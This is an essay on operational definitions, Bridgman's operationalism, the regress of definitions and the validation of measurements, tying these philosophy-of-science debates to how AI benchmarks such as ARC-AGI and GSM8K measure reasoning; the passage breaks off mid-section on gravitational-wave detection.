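# Operational definitions, the infinite-regress problem, and the measurement of intelligence in AI

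## Concepts, measurements and benchmarks

An operational definition explains a term by giving a procedure to carry out and a result to look for. Experimenters use such definitions constantly, and few people object to them. Operationalism, which the American physicist Percy Bridgman set out in 1927, is the much stronger view that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations scientists use to measure it. One long-standing objection is that any description of a procedure contains further terms, which on this view need procedures of their own, and it is hard to see where this could end. The dispute began in physics, spread to psychology, and now arises throughout the evaluation of AI systems, where researchers use test scores to define or estimate intelligence, reasoning and other abilities that nobody can observe directly.

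### Two tests of reasoning

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, ranked in opposite orders on two tests of the same supposed ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later model, lists both tests under "Abstract reasoning". On ARC-AGI-2, Sol scored 92.5% and Opus 5 scored 90.4%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

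Both tests come from ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so the system has to try moves to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. A grid puzzle is scored as solved or unsolved, while the score on the games depends on how many moves the system needs compared with people. When Opus 5 beat five games that no earlier model had beaten, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) took this as a demonstration of "strong logical reasoning". But Opus 5 was slightly behind on the grid puzzles. Which system reasons better, and how could we establish which test measures that correctly?

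Some of the conflict may be noise. The public version of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, so a lead of 2.1 points comes to two or three tasks. The gap on the games is far larger, but it depends on the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and relays its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew long. When OpenAI's staff reran the public games with the reasoning kept and the old record summarised, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This does not put Sol ahead of Opus 5, whose 30.2% comes from a different set of games, on which Sol scored 7.8% under the official harness.

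The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher but showed the same sensitivity. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, because it regards the first as a comparison of models through one minimal interface and the second as a measure of how well a model does with the memory features its maker built for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark and allows general-purpose settings that are open to every customer. That rule seems sensible, but it is a judgement, and a different one would have produced different scores.

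The two rankings might still differ even with better statistics and an agreed harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the earlier tests as measures of "passive fluid intelligence" (in psychology, fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge) and the games as a test of adapting on the fly. If that description is right, the rankings could both be correct because they measure different abilities. Neither would then settle which system reasons better, and answering that question would require a definition of "reasoning" that is independent of both tests.

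Much of the argument about AI benchmarks is about whether reasoning and intelligence are more like weight or hardness. If two spring scales give different weights for the same suitcase, at least one of them is wrong, because weight is the pull of gravity on the suitcase and there is only one such pull. Engineers measure a metal's hardness by pressing a diamond pyramid into it to get its Vickers number, or a diamond cone to get its Rockwell number, and for some materials the two numbers behave quite differently. They don't conclude from this that one of the machines is broken, and simply state which scale they used.

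### Operational and theoretical definitions

A standard example of an operational definition comes from the American psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems. He measured hunger by "time since last feeding", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). A researcher might count a rat as hungry after twelve hours without food, or count one rat as hungrier than another if it has gone longer without food. Any laboratory with a clock and a feeding log can apply the definition, and two laboratories that apply it will agree about which rats are hungry.

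A theoretical definition explains a term by its place in an account of how things work. For example, hunger might be defined as a bodily state that results from lack of food, subsides with eating, and drives an animal to look for food. This definition doesn't specify a procedure for measuring hunger, but it does explain why time since feeding is related to hunger and when it could be misleading. A sick rat, for instance, might turn away from a full dish after a day without food. The rat is hungry by definition if hunger means time since feeding, but it may not be hungry if hunger is the bodily state, in which case the measurement is wrong.

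Someone can say that time since feeding mismeasures hunger only if they have a concept of hunger separate from that procedure. Tolman had such a concept. He did not deny that hunger was a subjective feeling, but he wanted a tractable way to control for it in experiments. He could therefore use operational definitions routinely without being a strict operationalist. Most scientists who write operational definitions are in the same position.

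### From a construct to a score

Psychologists use the word "construct" for an attribute, such as intelligence or reasoning, that they infer from test results because they do not observe it directly. Intelligence is the best-known example. In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems, and many benchmarks are used to measure constructs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes such a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a "phenomenon", the paper's word for what the benchmark is meant to measure. The benchmark's makers then use the results to support a claim about that phenomenon.

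One example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, the share of answers identical to the answer key. A problem of this type might read, "A baker fills four trays with twelve rolls each and sells thirty rolls. How many are left?" The scoring program gives a mark for 18 and nothing for any other number, and the total is expressed as a percentage. It takes a further inference to claim that a model with a higher percentage is better at multi-step mathematical reasoning.

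That step can fail in ordinary ways. A model that has seen the baker problem before can repeat 18 from memory. Another may set the problem up correctly, get the final subtraction wrong and receive no credit for the rest. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a single accuracy figure mixes reasoning with language understanding, memorisation and the use of shortcuts. The choice of problems also matters. Bean and colleagues point to benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. The people who set such exams pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score gives little idea of how a model would cope with larger numbers.

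Benchmark makers do not always start from a settled idea of the construct they want to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences, 18.5% of which were about reasoning. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, meaning that rival definitions existed or that no clear one did. When a definition is contested, two teams can each build a careful benchmark for "reasoning" and measure different things. Construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a score supports a claim about the construct, is hardest to judge in these cases.

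Stating what the claim covers can make it more precise. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using it on a given occasion. In this sense, a claim of competence concerns a whole family of problems governed by one rule, including larger and reworded ones. Even strong models fell short of that standard on a family of ordering problems, though they did reasonably well within a limited range of complexity. Changing the vocabulary of the problems also changed the models' ranking, so two systems can apparently switch places even when the rule being tested stays the same. This makes the reversal between the grids and the games look less exceptional.

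### Meaning, evidence and existence

Arguments about measurement often confuse three questions that have separate answers. The question of meaning is what the word "hungry" means. The question of evidence is how we find out whether a particular rat is hungry. The question of existence is whether the rat has a state, apart from our tests, that the word refers to.

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. Everyone understands the phrase "the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died", and there was such a number, but no method will now recover it. Eighteenth-century chemists used the word "phlogiston" to mean a substance that escapes from things when they burn, and they took flames as evidence of its escape. The word had a meaning and the chemists had a test, but the substance did not exist.

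Strict operationalism merges meaning with evidence by defining a concept as nothing more than the method used to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, as the philosopher Donald Gillies emphasised, that there is then no point in asking whether a method of measurement is valid, because it is valid by definition. Bridgman initially assumed that two methods give two concepts, and he thought that anyone who believes both methods measure a single aspect of reality has to demonstrate it.

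The sentence "ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning" could mean three things. It could be a definition of "reasoning" as doing well at games like those in ARC-AGI-3, which may be useless but cannot be false. It could mean that success at the games is a good sign of reasoning, understood in some other way, and this can be checked against other signs of reasoning. Or it could mean that a single ability inside the model produces its success at the games and would produce success elsewhere. That is a claim about how the model works, and a high score alone does not establish it.

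ARC Prize distinguishes the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the evidence for it. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had reached AGI, and it maintained that position after GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. If ARC Prize had defined AGI as a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have qualified on the basis of that result alone.

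### Regress, circle and stopping point

When we define a word, we can then ask what the words in the definition mean. A learner of English looks up "big" in a dictionary and finds "large". The entry for "large" is "of great size", and the entry for "size" is "how big something is", so the definitions form a circle. If every entry led to a new word, without end, the definitions would form a regress. A printed dictionary contains a limited number of words, so a chain of look-ups within it must eventually return to an earlier word or reach one that has no entry. The chain can also stop at a word the learner already understands, perhaps because somebody once pointed at an elephant and said "big".

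An endless regress of definitions never gives a word a meaning. A circular definition explains nothing to a person who knows none of the words in the circle, though a learner who half understands "size" may learn something from the entry for "big". Stopping at some word does work, but it leaves that word undefined, and one can fairly ask why it was all right to stop there.

Definitions that consist of procedures have the same problem. "Time since last feeding" contains the words "time" and "feeding". The experimenter needs a clock to measure time, and some reason to think that its ticks are evenly spaced, and also has to decide whether a lick of sugar water counts as feeding. Someone who demands a further procedure at each of these points faces the same three possibilities as the learner, and the main positions differ largely over which one to accept and how serious its drawbacks are.

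Operationalists hold that a concept is just the operations used to measure it, so the grids and the games define two concepts that share a name. Conventionalists hold that the chain of definitions ends when people agree to tie a word to a particular procedure or object, and that this agreement can be convenient or clumsy, but not true or false. A third group accepts that every measure starts out imperfect, but argues that measures become more trustworthy as people repeatedly use each to correct the others, which makes the circularity a means of progress. Realists about constructs believe that an attribute such as intelligence exists whether or not anyone tests for it, and that a test measures the attribute only if differences in it cause the differences in scores.

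## Bridgman's operationalism: a concept is the way it is measured

Operationalism grew out of two problems Percy Bridgman faced as a physicist at Harvard. His experiments reached pressures that no existing gauge could measure, and for his teaching he had to make sense of Einstein's relativity, which had changed what physicists meant by time.

### Pressure gauges and distant clocks

When Bridgman began his experiments, around 1905, the practical limit for laboratory work was about 3,000 kilograms per square centimetre, roughly 3,000 times atmospheric pressure. Beyond that, the apparatus leaked. Bridgman devised a seal that tightened as the pressure rose, and he won the Nobel Prize for this work. In *Award ceremony speech*, Lindh (1946) credited him with reaching 20,000 kilograms per square centimetre in his early experiments, 100,000 later, and more than 400,000 in certain cases.

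Bridgman also needed a way to tell that the pressure was 20,000. Kemble and Birch (1970), in *Percy Williams Bridgman*, report that his first concern was apparently to establish a scale of pressure, not to set records. He improved the free-piston gauge, in which the fluid pushes on a piston of known area and the experimenter measures the force that balances it. For everyday work he preferred a coil of manganin, an alloy whose electrical resistance rises with pressure, because he could seal it inside the apparatus. By comparing the coil with the piston gauge, he showed that the resistance rises linearly with pressure up to at least 12,000. His 1911 piston gauge worked only up to 13,000, so anyone who reads a much higher pressure off the coil has to assume that the relationship stays linear and cannot check this with that gauge.

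The second problem came from the classroom. In 1914 a colleague's death left Bridgman with two advanced courses in electrodynamics to teach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces his first real encounter with Einstein's special theory of relativity to these courses. Physicists before Einstein assumed that whether two events happen at the same time does not depend on the observer. Einstein asked how anyone would determine that two events were simultaneous. For events far apart, he proposed that an observer halfway between them check whether light from both arrives together.

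Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, leaving scorch marks on both the train and the track. Someone standing beside the track, halfway between the marks on the rails, sees the two flashes at the same time and concludes that the strikes were simultaneous. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the front flash and sees it first. She is also halfway between the scorch marks on the train, so by the same procedure she concludes that lightning hit the front first. Neither has made a mistake, because whether the strikes were simultaneous depends on which observer carries out the procedure.

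In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) argued that physicists should have left room for this discovery long before Einstein made it. They had defined time by the properties they supposed it to have. Newton, for example, wrote of an absolute time that flows evenly "without regard to anything external". If they had looked at how they timed distant events, they would have noticed that the procedure always involves an observer, and that the observer's motion might therefore matter. No procedure would determine the absolute time of anything, so Bridgman concluded that the phrase "absolute time" is meaningless, not that absolute time does not exist.

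Bridgman proposed defining concepts by operations, writing that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". For a physical concept such as length, these operations are physical, and for a mathematical one such as continuity, they are mental. A physicist who defines time by a procedure she has carried out avoids the risk of defining it by properties that nothing in nature has. Bridgman hoped that physicists who kept to such definitions would never need another revolution like Einstein's.

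### Length from goal posts to electrons

Bridgman's main example was length, a concept few people think needs explaining. To measure a house plot, we lay a rod along one side, mark where it ends, move it up to the mark and count how many times it fits. Even this takes care, since a rod expands when warm and changes length slightly under its own weight when held upright. Bridgman added that, in principle, a full description would include the rod's path and acceleration between placings. We leave these out only because experience so far suggests they make no difference.

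A moving tram is harder to measure. We could jump aboard with the rod and measure as before, but this doesn't work for objects too fast to board. Einstein's procedure uses a row of observers with synchronised clocks. Two of them find that they were level with the front and back of the object at the same agreed instant, and they measure the distance between their positions with a rod. For a tram at rest, the two procedures give the same answer. At six-tenths of the speed of light, a passenger would find that a metre stick on board is a metre long, but the observers beside the track would get 80 centimetres. Bridgman saw no contradiction, because he thought that "length" means something different in each case.

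Surveyors measure large pieces of land by taping one side and calculating the rest from angles, which they find by sighting on distant points. They assume that light travels in straight lines and that triangles of light obey Euclid's geometry. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss checked that the angles of one very large triangle add up to 180 degrees, but nobody had checked its sides with a metre stick. We can also measure distance with light signals. If a flash returns from a mirror after a millionth of a second, it has travelled about 300 metres, so the mirror is about 150 metres away. A tape would give the same answer, but to calculate the distance from the flash we need a clock and the speed of light.

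Astronomers can't measure the distance to a star with a tape or by timing a reflection. For the nearer stars, they use parallax, the shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. For stars too distant to show a measurable shift, they can use brightness. They assume that two stars with the same type of spectrum give out the same amount of light, so if one looks 10,000 times fainter, it must be 100 times farther away. Bridgman held that putting a star at 100,000 light years is "an entire different kind of thing" from putting a goal post at 100 metres.

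Very small lengths cause similar trouble. A machinist can measure them by stacking polished steel blocks, but as the lengths shrink, dirt between the blocks starts to matter, then films of moisture and gas. Eventually the blocks have no sharp edges, because they consist of atoms. Physicists calculated the spacing between layers of atoms in a crystal, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres, by putting X-ray results into an equation from the wave theory of light. Bridgman could accept this figure because physicists had checked it against other evidence, including the densities of crystals.

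He was much less happy with the diameter of the electron, which physicists then gave as about 10⁻¹³ centimetres. They had calculated it from the equations of electrodynamics, which nobody could test at that scale without an independent way to measure lengths there. Collision experiments have since justified his suspicion, finding no sign that the electron has a diameter. Textbooks still give a "classical electron radius" of about that order, but it is a useful combination of constants that doesn't correspond to any physical size.

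Bridgman concluded from these cases that different operations define different concepts, which strictly ought to have different names. But he allowed one name for two procedures if they give the same results, within experimental error, wherever we can carry out both. Measuring a field by tape and by sighting gives the same result, so a surveyor may call both results lengths. He regarded this purely as a convenience, and a risky one, because more accurate instruments might some day show that the two procedures give different results in less familiar conditions. Physicists had to remember these "joints in our conceptual structure" if they wanted to do without "the services of the unborn Einsteins".

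### Constructs with more than one operation

Bridgman's rule about length seems to imply that two methods can't measure the same thing. But in a much less familiar part of the same book, he came close to endorsing the opposite view for the constructs of physics.

One of Bridgman's examples was the stress inside a solid body, such as a loaded beam. Engineers can't observe the interior of the beam without cutting it open, so they calculate the stress from the forces on its surface. They can also observe effects that didn't go into the calculation: the beam changes shape, a transparent model of it alters the light that passes through, and under a large enough load the beam stays bent or breaks. Bridgman thought that these independent effects give us the right to call the stress physically real, whereas with the calculation alone it would be just a convenient piece of mathematics.

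But Bridgman refused to call the electric field real, although he knew that nearly every physicist did. To find the field E at a point, a physicist places a small charge q there, measures the force F on it and divides F by q. She repeats this with smaller and smaller charges, and E is the limit of F/q as q goes to zero. Bridgman could find no evidence for the field apart from the forces on charges that physicists use to define it. Atoms had once been in the same position. Chemists invented them to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, and for a long time there was no other evidence. By 1927 so much had accumulated that Bridgman was as sure of atoms as of his own hands and feet.

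This can be consistent with the rule about length if the calculation from surface forces gives "stress" its meaning, and calling the stress real means only that it goes along with bending, breaking and changes in the light. But Bridgman also wrote that constructs of this kind "could be defined in several alternative ways", and by his own rule, several definitions should give several constructs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he valued concepts that connect several measurable quantities because experiments can test each connection. That is a sensible reason to want more than one operation, but it does not provide a way to decide when two operations belong to a single concept.

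### When two methods agree

The philosopher L. J. Russell raised this difficulty when he reviewed the book in 1928. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) sets out Russell's argument. Suppose a tape and a triangulation both put the side of a field at 37 metres. If they measure two unrelated concepts, the match is no more significant than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape around their chest both reading 37. And the surveyors would have no reason to worry if one method gave 37 metres and the other gave 45.

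Bridgman's overlap rule gives him part of an answer. The thermometer and the chest measurement match by accident and will stop matching for a thinner person, while the two surveying methods match in field after field. An operationalist can treat the surveying methods' agreement as a discovered regularity, rely on it, and look for a fault when it fails. But he can't give the ordinary explanation, that the field has a certain length and both methods measure it.

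Russell's other objection is harder to answer. If each set of operations defines its own concept, two rulers define two concepts, and so does one ruler used by two people or on two different days. Bridgman wanted to ignore such variations because they don't affect the result. But measuring a field by triangulation instead of with a tape doesn't affect the result either, and he counted those as two concepts. So two measurements can't count as the same operation just because their results agree. He might have replied that triangulation depends on an assumption about light, while swapping one ruler for another does not. This is a reasonable way to sort operations, but it relies on a theory of what matters to a measurement, and operations were supposed to give theoretical terms their meaning.

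Green, in *Operationism again*, calls Russell's criticism decisive. In his view, several measurements can share a concept only if the concept is in some way separate from all of them. This seems right as a criticism of strict operationalism, but it leaves open what the separate concept is. It could refer to a property of the field or get its meaning from a theory that connects the procedures.

In 1966, the philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would produce too many concepts to manage in practice, and an endless number in theory. For example, a mercury thermometer depends on the expansion of a liquid, and a platinum thermometer on the electrical resistance of a wire. If they define separate concepts, "metals expand when their temperature rises" becomes two laws, and every new type of thermometer adds another. Hempel believed that science should describe the world with a few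 concepts connected by many laws. To achieve that, scientists must sometimes change how they measure something when a newly discovered law gives them reason to.

Bridgman was not convinced that nature has a simple, unified description. The history of mass gives some support to both him and Hempel. Physicists can measure an object's mass by how strongly it resists a push or by how strongly gravity pulls on it. Because they treated these as two quantities, they could test whether the two agree. They do, to very high precision, and Einstein made that agreement a foundation of his general theory of relativity. If physicists had assumed at the start that the two were one quantity, they might have missed the discovery. But Einstein was looking for a common explanation, and a physicist content with two concepts would have had little reason to look for one. Hempel's objection is therefore much stronger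 against keeping concepts separate permanently than against separating them at first.

### Better measurements and broader operations

Gillies's point that a defining method is valid by definition also makes it hard to explain how one method can be better than another. Most people think that a digital watch keeps better time than a clockwork one. Green points out that this makes sense only if there is a time apart from the readings of particular watches. Schlesinger (1967), in *Operationalism*, credits Russell with similarly observing in 1928 that scientists constantly call some operations better than others, and must be comparing them with something.

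An operationalist can keep part of what we mean by a "better" watch, namely consistency. Ten digital watches that still agree after a month are more consistent than ten clockwork ones that have drifted apart. But watches that agree can still all run slow, and an operationalist who defines time by those watches has to say that this is impossible.

Bridgman's own laboratory provides an example. To calibrate his manganin coils, he used the pressure at which mercury melts at 0 °C, which he put at 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre from his observations of 1911. That number entered all the compressibility measurements he made with the coils. Kemble and Birch cite a redetermination from 1963 that gave 7,715.6, which suggests that he was off by about 1%. Bridgman could have accepted this error and still held that the piston gauge defines pressure, by saying that he had used it imperfectly. But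 using it perfectly would require a piston that never sticks and whose area stays exactly known under enormous loads, and nobody has ever carried out that operation. Bridgman spent years working out corrections for effects like these, which would have been unnecessary if pressure were just whatever the gauge reads.

By 1938 Bridgman had conceded that his statement about synonymy was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now wrote that to know what he meant by a term, he would have to know the conditions under which he would use it. Measuring is only one of those conditions. We also talk about length when we say that a sofa won't fit through a door, and if sofas that should fit according to our measurements regularly got stuck, our measuring method would be a bad one. The change makes Gillies's question about validity sensible again, but it gives up the original definition.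 The psychologist B. F. Skinner, whom many readers would associate with operationism, also thought that the original claim "cannot be taken literally", according to an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*.

At a symposium in Boston in 1953, the Yale physicist Henry Margenau discussed what should count as an "operation". If the word covers only laboratory procedures, operationalism excludes too much. Quantum physicists, for instance, use a wave function to calculate the probabilities of different results, and no instrument reads its value directly. Even the distance to a star requires calculation. But if thinking and calculating also count, operationalism excludes almost nothing. Newton could have defended absolute time by saying that he used it in his calculations.

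Bridgman never meant to limit operations to laboratory work. He included mental operations in 1927 and later accepted "paper-and-pencil" operations, as long as the theory made contact with instruments somewhere. But Newton's mechanics meets this looser rule, since it predicts where astronomers will see the planets. To reject absolute time under the same rule, Bridgman would also have to argue that the predictions would be just as good without the word "absolute". That may well be a good argument, but it is about which parts of a theory are needed for its predictions, and it does not follow from a definition of meaning.

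The looser rule also brought Bridgman close to people he had criticised. In 1949 he accused Einstein of forgetting his own lesson when he developed general relativity, because Bridgman thought the theory's basic quantities were too far from anything a physicist could measure. Einstein answered that not every assertion in a physical theory has to be testable by itself. The physicist R. B. Lindsay pointed out that Bridgman's later position amounted to the same view. Schlesinger reports a common complaint that operationalism had by then become a platitude, since scientists had always rejected theories with no bearing on observation. Of the four objections, Margenau's seems the most damaging, because Bridgman never found a meaning of "operation" that would exclude absolute time and still admit the wave function.

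At the same symposium, Bridgman said that he felt only a historical connection with operationalism, a word he abhorred. "I have created a Frankenstein," he complained. By then psychologists had turned his remarks into a movement that he did not support. He described his own contribution as the attitude that it is more useful to analyse science into the things people do than into objects. He also admitted that he had not worked out what makes an operation suitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he probably never intended a general theory of meaning, and his later writings support this reading. Still, he wrote the sentence about synonymy himself and put it in italics. In 1959 he said he found it incomprehensible that he had once expected to protect himself against every "bright new idea".

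### Carrying a concept beyond its range

Bridgman's warning about extending concepts still holds. A measurement procedure works only within a certain range, but we can use the word for what it measures outside that range. As he put it, "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff". Mathematics has the same weakness. The equations of motion apply in the same way to a star drifting into our galaxy and an electron circling a nucleus, although physicists locate them in completely different ways.

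The word "now" works well for events in one room. Bridgman called this everyday notion of time a "blunted tool" outside its original range, and warned against imagining that events on the star Arcturus are happening "now" in the sense that events around us are. Arcturus is about 37 light years away. If an airliner flies towards it at 900 kilometres an hour, a passenger and a person on the ground directly below who both use Einstein's procedure will differ by about sixteen minutes over which events on Arcturus are happening at that moment. The wording of the question "What is happening on Arcturus now?" doesn't show that the answer depends on how the person asking it is moving.

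Bridgman allowed such extensions. He expected physicists to talk about regions no experiment had reached, and he thought familiar laws would probably hold, at least roughly, just beyond the known range. But he wanted physicists to remember that they were extrapolating and that only later experiments could justify doing so.

This advice makes more sense without the claim that a concept means nothing more than its operations. If temperature were whatever a mercury thermometer reads, a kiln hot enough to boil the mercury would have no temperature, and there would be nothing to extend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that we have other grounds for still using the word there, including things we can do without measuring anything. A potter heats the kiln past the thermometer's limit by burning more fuel, just as she heated it up to that point, and it cools in the same way when the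 fire goes out. She therefore has good reason to think that the kiln still has a temperature, but much less reason to trust any particular number for it until somebody invents another thermometer and compares it with the old one where their ranges overlap.

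## How operational definitions lead to an infinite regress

To follow Bridgman's original rule, the potter would have to define "temperature" by describing how to use a thermometer. That description would contain words such as "length" and "level", which under the same rule mean nothing until she has described operations for them too.

### Four claims that can't all be true

The regress argument starts from four claims:

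1. Every scientific term needs an operational definition.
2. Every operational definition contains at least one scientific term.
3. No term may help to define itself, either directly or through a chain of other definitions.
4. Every chain of definitions runs out of new terms at some point.

Operationalists have stated the demand for definitions almost in these words. Skinner wrote that "we must explicate an operational definition for every term" or else put up with the vagueness of everyday speech, according to an extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation. Dewey (2007), an online psychology text, still teaches that a researcher must define each word in a claim by operations, and that a claim without such definitions is "just words". The other three claims seem like common sense. Experimenters explain their procedures in words, a circular definition is no use to a beginner, and nobody can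 learn an endless list of terms.

The term "hunger" illustrates the conflict. It has an operational definition (claim 1), which contains a scientific term (claim 2) other than "hunger" (claim 3). If that term is "time", then by the same reasoning the definition of "time" contains a term that is neither "time" nor "hunger", perhaps "clock", and the definition of "clock" contains a term that is none of these three. Each definition adds a new term, so the chain never ends, which contradicts claim 4.

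We therefore have to give up at least one claim. If we give up claim 4, the chain can go on forever. If we give up claim 3, it can return to an earlier term. If we give up claim 1 or claim 2, it can stop, either at a term that has no operational definition or at a definition that contains no further terms.

An endless chain of definitions involves no contradiction, since each term has a definition that uses the next one. But if everyone in an endless queue sincerely promises to lend a pound to the person in front as soon as the person behind lends them one, nobody ever gets a pound. Similarly, if every term gets its meaning only from the next, it is hard to see how any of them could have a meaning.

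Real vocabularies are finite, and in a finite vocabulary a chain of definitions that doesn't stop must contain a circle. Suppose there are n terms, and the definition of each contains at least one of the n. Start with any term t₀, pick a term t₁ from its definition, pick t₂ from the definition of t₁, and continue as far as tₙ. The chain has n + 1 entries but there are only n terms, so some term appears twice, say as tᵢ and later as tⱼ. The part of the chain from tᵢ to tⱼ is therefore a circle.

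For example, suppose a science has only the terms "hunger", "time", "clock" and "regular". Hunger is time since feeding, time is what a clock shows, a clock is a device with a regular tick, and a tick is regular if the time between ticks is always the same. Following the definitions from "hunger" leads to "time", "clock", "regular" and then back to "time". "Hunger" isn't part of the circle, but its definition depends on "time", which is. Adding more terms may make the circle longer, but it can't remove it.

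### Length and temperature

For example, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) wrote in *Conjectures and Refutations* that we can't describe how to measure length without a rudimentary theory of heat and of how to measure temperature, and that measuring temperature in turn involves measuring lengths.

Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius. A rod that is one metre long at 20 °C is therefore 0.12 millimetres longer at 30 °C. A carpenter can ignore this difference, but an engineer fitting a bearing can't. A definition of length precise enough for the engineer has to specify the rod's temperature, and engineers have agreed on 20 °C as the standard.

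To find out whether the rod is at 20 °C, we need a thermometer. We can make a simple one by marking the level of mercury in a glass tube, first in melting ice and then in steam from boiling water, and dividing the distance between the marks into 100 equal parts. But these parts must be equal in length, so our definition of temperature depends on length, which we defined using temperature.

Using a different thermometer may only make the circle longer. A platinum thermometer relies on electrical resistance rather than the length of a column, and we can calculate resistance from voltage and current. But until 2019 the international definition of the ampere, the unit of current, referred to the force between two wires one metre apart, so it still depended on length.

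Gillies, who took up Popper's example, imagined experimenters who start without the concepts of length and temperature and propose that rods of many materials have lengths proportional to their temperatures. Testing this law seems hopeless because they don't yet know how to measure either length or temperature.

An operationalist can't avoid the problem by defining length as what a perfect rod measures. As Pruss (2021) explains in *Measuring rods*, a perfect rod is one that always keeps the same length, so the definition already uses the concept of length. Length can't be whatever real rods measure either, because real rods change length as they age and when the jolt of being moved slightly distorts them. Pruss suggests instead that distance is the most natural of the quantities that rods measure reliably, but he accepts that this is not a purely operational definition.

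In practice this circularity causes little error, because even a poor thermometer is good enough to correct a ruler very accurately. If the thermometer is wrong by one degree, the metre rod is wrong by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Experimenters can therefore start with rough lengths, use them to make a thermometer, and use the thermometer to correct the lengths. One of the main answers to the regress is based on this idea. But the experimenters need some grasp of length to begin with, and a strict operationalist has to explain where it comes from.

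Popper believed that attempts to describe measurement without theory are "always circular". One example can't establish that, and a child can line up a stick with the edge of a table without any theory of heat. The circularity arises when someone asks for a precise definition in which every term is also defined operationally.

### Electrons and clocks

Bridgman had found circles of this kind himself. One led to his doubts about the diameter of the electron. Physicists could not test the field equations of electrodynamics at that scale without measuring lengths, and could not measure those lengths without the equations. Bridgman called this a "vicious circle" and concluded that length stops being an independent concept at this scale and fuses with the concepts of electricity. *Notes to Operationalism* (Chang, 2019) quotes him making the same complaint about the statement that a collision stops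 an electron in 10⁻¹⁸ seconds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this partly as a worry about losing ways to test a theory. An electrician who can measure voltage, current and resistance separately can check whether voltage equals current times resistance. But if she can find the resistance only by dividing the voltage by the current, the equation will hold for any pair of readings. Physicists who had to get the electron's size from the field equations were in a similar position.

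Bridgman's other circle concerned clocks. Physicists need clocks to discover the laws of physics, but they trust a clock to tick evenly because of the laws that govern its mechanism. He considered a clock in which light bounces between mirrors at the two ends of a metre stick, and each trip counts as one unit of time. Nobody could use this clock to check whether the speed of light is constant, because each trip would count as one unit however fast the light went. A tuning fork or a spinning wheel doesn't depend on light, but its size and mass may change when it moves. To correct for that we need the laws of mechanics, which we wanted the clock to help us discover. Bridgman thought physicists might escape this circle by guessing the laws, correcting the clock and repeating, but he knew of no analysis that showed it would work.

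Bridgman also applied the problem to a prediction of Einstein's general theory of relativity. If a vibrating atom keeps time like a clock, light from atoms in the Sun should be slightly redder than light from the same kind of atom on Earth. Bridgman asked whether astronomers who found this reddening would have shown that the theory is true, that atoms are clocks, or only that atoms have some connection to the rest of nature.

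### Checking the test

Bridgman's question about whether atoms keep accurate time leads to a validation regress, in which every test needs a further test to show that it is sound. Even an astronomer who knows what "time" means needs another clock to check the atoms against, and then she has to check that clock too. The same thing happens when one AI model grades another's answers and researchers have to check the grader. In a definitional regress, by contrast, every term needs a further definition.

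One regress can end while the other continues. Suppose everyone agrees that "metre" means the length of a particular metal bar in Paris. This ends the chain of definitions for "metre", but a surveyor still needs to know whether her tape matches the bar, and whether the instrument that compared them was working. For a strict operationalist, the chain of tests ends instead, because, as Gillies pointed out, a method that defines a concept is automatically valid. The words that describe the method still need definitions.

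Psychologists face the validation regress whenever they measure a construct. Green gives the example of measuring anger by how loudly someone speaks. To check that loud people are angry, a researcher might measure their blood pressure, but then she has to check whether blood pressure is a good sign of anger. Slife, Wright and Yanchar argue in *Using Operational Definitions in Research* (2016) that researchers can never measure the relation between an operational definition and its construct, and have to assess it on conceptual grounds. This is right if it means that no measurement can establish this relation by itself, but measurements can still provide evidence for it. If people speak louder after an insult and also report feeling angry, loudness is a more plausible measure of anger than it was before.

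### Gravitational waves

The British sociologist Harry Collins found a validation regress in physics. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were large aluminium bars that should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Other physicists built their own bars, and most found nothing.

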